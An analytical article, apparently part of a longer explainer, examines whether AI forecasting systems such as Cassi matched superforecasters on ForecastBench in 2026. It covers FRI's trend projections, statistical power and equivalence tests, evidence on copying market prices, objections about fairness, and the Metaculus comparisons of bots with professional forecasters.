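FRI had been projecting when models would match superforecasters since the relaunch. It fitted a straight line to the scores over time of models that had set a new accuracy record, then extended the line to the superforecasters' score. In October 2025 the line showed scores improving by 0.016 a year, almost exactly the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 alone (0.030 in 23 months).

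| Published | Overall parity (95% interval) | Dataset questions | Market questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) | Not given | Not given |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 (April 2026 to May 2028) | Not given | Not given |
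| What happened | Likely parity announced July 2026 | Matched in May 2026 | Cassi ahead from 29 June 2026 |

The first two projections put overall parity later than parity on either type of question, probably because each line follows the best model in its own category. In October 2025, o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, and no single model matched both of those results. Something similar happened in summer 2026. By the end of June, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions and passed them on market questions, but the superforecasters were still first overall on 6 July.

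The projection moved by six months between January and March, although the leading systems and their 0.017 gap had not changed. Kučinskas and colleagues attribute the last two months of that shift to the switch to the Brier Index. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, because equal improvements in the Brier score add more index points as scores get better. For example, improving from 0.117 to 0.102 adds 2.3 points, while improving from 0.102 to 0.087 adds 2.4. A line that assumes the same number of points every year therefore takes slightly longer to reach the target. FRI had no strong evidence that progress was closer to linear on one scale than on the other.

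The other four months probably came from a small change in the fitted line. A gap of 0.017 closes in about 14 months at a rate of 0.015 per year, and in 17 months at 0.012 per year. Because the line is fitted to so few record-setting models, a few newly resolved questions could shift it that much.

The January projections for the two question types missed by only one or two months. The overall projections were too late, and the March revisions moved them further from what happened. All four intervals included July 2026, but they were so wide that this is a weak test. Kučinskas and colleagues also note that the intervals cover only uncertainty about where the trend line lies, and assume that progress continues in a straight line. Progress on market questions instead jumped between April and August.

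The overall projections were probably less wrong than the dates suggest, because they used a different standard from FRI's July statement. The projections estimated when the best system's score would equal the superforecasters' score. The statement required only that the difference not be statistically significant, which normally happens earlier. In July, Cassi was close to meeting both standards, while the xAI and Google DeepMind entries met only the easier one.

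Most people FRI surveyed expected the milestone later. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the results, which FRI published on 23 February 2026 as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Several superforecasters gave an early date because of the benchmark's design, and one pointed out that with so many entries, some system would eventually pass by chance. Another thought the last improvements would be "brutally hard" for AI, because a model would have to avoid overconfidence across many unusual types of question.

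The survey question was about beating the superforecasters, and parity falls short of that. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues contrasted two public predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two years. If FRI's July judgment is right, AI still reached parity slightly sooner than even Cowen predicted.

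## Does the 2026 result show that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters?

The July 2026 result shows that the best AI systems had come close to superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions, but not that they were equally accurate. The two groups never answered the same questions, and the test could easily miss a modest difference. The forecasting site Metaculus provides better evidence of equal accuracy, because professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions there and had almost equal scores in summer 2026.

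### A human line from July 2024

The Cassi entry that passed the superforecasters on market questions dates from 10 May 2026, almost two years after their forecasts. It was ahead on 29 June, the day its 50-day wait ended. FRI has to estimate how the two would have compared on the same questions.

For market questions, FRI measures each forecaster against the market price on the due date. This assumes that the price was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. It may have become harder, for example if traders now use AI forecasts, in which case Cassi's score understates its skill. The questions also ran for different lengths of time. All of Cassi's questions that Dominus analysed on 11 August had resolved within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had two years to resolve. If markets are easier to beat over one of those periods, the adjustment does not correct for it.

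For dataset questions, other models provide the link, as they did for GPT-4.5 in 2025, but the chain of models is now longer. Because of FRI's one-year limit on models in the difficulty estimates, any model that forecast alongside the superforecasters had dropped out by July 2025 at the latest. The models used to estimate the difficulty of Cassi's questions must have cut-offs after May 2025. Developers usually release a model some months after its cut-off, so at least one more model probably has to connect the two groups, and each connection adds error.

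The calculation also treats each model's skill as constant. Suppose a model scores 0.15 one year and 0.17 the next on equally hard questions, only because its knowledge is out of date. The calculation would treat the later questions as 0.02 harder and give everyone who answered them 0.02 of unearned credit, as much as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025. The one-year limit and the inclusion of the data series' current value in the prompt both reduce this bias, but any that remains favours newer systems.

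Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides a little new evidence that superforecasters can still beat a market. It compares forecasts and prices from the day before the election in 16 states. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still too close to call. The gap of 0.015 is close to the 0.017 gap on ForecastBench. But the results of 16 races on one night are far from independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won, so correctly favoring one party could explain much of the result.

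### How much the test could miss

Of the 90 market questions in the 2024 human survey, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score on them was −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so they may have beaten the market by a wide margin or hardly at all. Cassi's score of −0.0220 is about as uncertain. The two intervals imply standard errors of 0.0086 and 0.0089, and because there are no shared questions to cancel out the noise, the errors combine in full:

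standard error of the difference = √(0.0086² + 0.0089²) ≈ 0.0124

95% interval for Cassi minus superforecasters = −0.0047 ± 1.96 × 0.0124 ≈ −0.029 to 0.020

Cassi could therefore be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.0047 would require more than 50 times as many resolved questions for each side.

Market questions make up half of the overall score, so they contribute a standard error of about 0.0062 to it. Even if the dataset half had no error, the superforecasters would need an overall lead of about 0.010 (1.64 × 0.0062) for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test. An AI system that was truly 0.010 worse would therefore be classed as "statistically indistinguishable" from them at least half the time.

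Failing to find a difference does not prove equality. With fewer resolved human questions, the test would have been even weaker, and more AI systems would have passed it. To show that two things are equal, statisticians use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.010, the market comparison fails because its interval extends well past the margin on both sides.

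The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) acknowledged much of this in July. It mentioned the age of the human forecasts, the substantial overlap between intervals, and the chance that results would shift as more questions resolved.

FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. It had apparently published no results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at FRI, still relied on the July announcement. In a new round, people and current AI systems could forecast the same questions. FRI would then no longer need to compare them through a chain of models and could use the more precise paired comparison it used in 2024. The market half of the questions would still take time to resolve, since a third of the 2024 market questions were open after two years.

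### Is the AI just copying the market?

Bastani and colleagues at FRI raised this problem in 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. They matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. In its July reply to FRI, Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems of 2026 were also staying this close to market prices.

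A high correlation with market prices is weak evidence of copying on its own. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will agree with most of those. Suppose a forecaster matches the market price of 3% on nine questions but forecasts 90% on a tenth, where the price is 50%. The correlation is exactly 1, despite a 40-point disagreement on the only uncertain question. GPT-4.5's exact matches with market prices are better evidence that it copied them.

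Dominus tested whether entrants had beaten the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. These counts are corrected for running 527 tests, which would otherwise produce some winners by luck. Without the correction, the evidence of beating the market was strongest for Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

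The test uses the due-date price, which is harder to beat than the freeze value in the prompt, so Dominus is incorrect to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. Some of them may have roughly matched that price. Submitting the freeze value unchanged would earn a Brier Index of 70.9, and 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored above that. Against the freeze value, Cassi and the superforecasters each look about 0.008 better than the test suggests.

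Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for Cassi and the superforecasters because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks earlier. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark since 2024, but not for Cassi. FRI singled out Cassi because it was top of the leaderboard, and Dominus tested it on largely the same results, so Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is too low.

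| Forecaster or strategy | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Submitting the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Submitting the freeze value | 70.9 |
| FRI's model runs with the freeze value (median) | 68.1 |
| FRI's model runs without it (median) | 51.5 |

In FRI's own runs, models scored about 16 points better when they were given the market price, and would have scored almost three points better still by copying it. Ordinary models with simple prompts therefore got nearly all their accuracy on these questions from the market price, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

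Copying these prices can't explain a score as high as Cassi's unless Cassi was also lucky. But the score doesn't show that Cassi forecasts independently, because its system compares each forecast with the market price and may revise the forecast when the two differ. Cassi could also gain by looking up other markets. If a question comes from Manifold, where people bet play money, a real-money market on the same event may have a more accurate price. Cassi could copy that price and beat Manifold's without making its own judgment about the event. To find out how much Cassi depends on markets, someone would have to run the current system with and without access to them.

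The superforecasters had the freeze values too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying also can't explain how AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, because those questions have no market price to copy.

Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, tried to measure what forecasters add to the price in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). The method first predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and records how much the fit improves:

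ΔLL = log-likelihood(price and forecast) − log-likelihood(price alone)

A forecaster less accurate than the market can still do well on this measure if its forecasts contain information the market price doesn't. Across 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, models added about 0.001 per question, with no improvement over time. Superforecasters added about 0.09, which is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60% to about 66%, but that figure comes from a single round in 2024 with 56 questions. Outside systems with research tools did somewhat better than FRI's runs, though Vaticinus Research calls that signal fragile. The study dates from 13 June, when few of the questions Cassi had answered in May could have resolved. It is therefore weak evidence about the systems in FRI's parity claim, though it is good evidence about ordinary models.

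Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system in it was about as accurate as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve cut rates, but the extra confidence improved their score very little, since a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 and one of 100% scores 0. The Federal Reserve normally meets eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

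### Was it a fair contest?

Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are reasonable. It says that superforecasters in the 2024 survey were "working largely alone", although randomised trials have found that teams do better. The claim that they worked alone is only partly right, because FRI let them discuss and revise their forecasts in the second half of the survey, but they did have less support than Good Judgment's own teams. Good Judgment says that even a basic paid project has critics who challenge the forecasts and at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with about eight in the survey.

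More forecasters would probably have helped only a little. If forecasters' individual errors are independent, averaging eight forecasts removes 87.5% of the variance those errors cause, and averaging 16 removes 93.75%. Better discussion might have helped more, but nobody has measured how much it would have improved these forecasts.

Good Judgment also objects that the survey didn't let superforecasters update their forecasts as news came in. This doesn't bias the comparison, because AI entrants can't revise a submitted forecast either. It makes the test less like real forecasting work, where people would update their forecasts, but AI systems could also update theirs, and more cheaply.

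The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. AI teams now know the types of dataset question and where the answers come from, and can tune their systems accordingly, while the superforecasters saw such questions for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much like dataset questions. Its clients more often ask about new political situations with little data. It says AI has not matched superforecasters on such questions, but admits that the sample is small.

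ForecastBench also has only yes/no questions, and since its relaunch it has not tested combinations of events. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen if something else happens first) when FRI tested them around November 2025. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters. AI could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench but not in other kinds of forecasting.

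FRI also compares the best of hundreds of AI entries with a single human benchmark, a problem some superforecasters had foreseen. Suppose ten entries are equally skilled and chance affects each score independently, with a standard error of 0.009. On average, the best-scoring entry will look about 0.014 better than it is, which is three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because entries that answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Picking the best entry also does not explain the whole pattern well, since systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind all came close.

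The format also gave the humans an advantage by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. A reader of the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues raised this objection, but it applies less to the 2026 leaders, because Cassi combines several models and xAI averages eight runs.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

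Metaculus avoids many of these problems by having people and AI systems (bots) forecast the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the bots on 99 questions from early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. Cassi was one of the ten bots.

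The score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
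| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 (implied by p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, they gave it only 0.3% less. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. In its July 2026 reply to FRI, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that professionals led "by a large margin", but that lead has now almost disappeared.

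The summer result still does not prove that the bots forecast as well as the professionals, who could have been ahead or behind by about six points. But the bots got a similar result two seasons in a row, and the narrower spring interval rules out a professional lead close to those of 2025.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. According to Wilson, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The bots seem to have gained more from being grouped into a team, but only when Metaculus chose the team carefully. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, so the near-tie applies only to the best AI systems.

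Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, are less informative. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup on 20 August, but calls such results closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Rankings in the Cup depend partly on how many questions people answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

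The Metaculus professionals are a different group from the superforecasters in FRI's survey, although both were chosen for their past accuracy. The professionals may also have used AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use it for research and to supplement their analysis. If the professionals did, the bots nearly matched people who had AI assistance, a harder standard than the superforecasters of July 2024.
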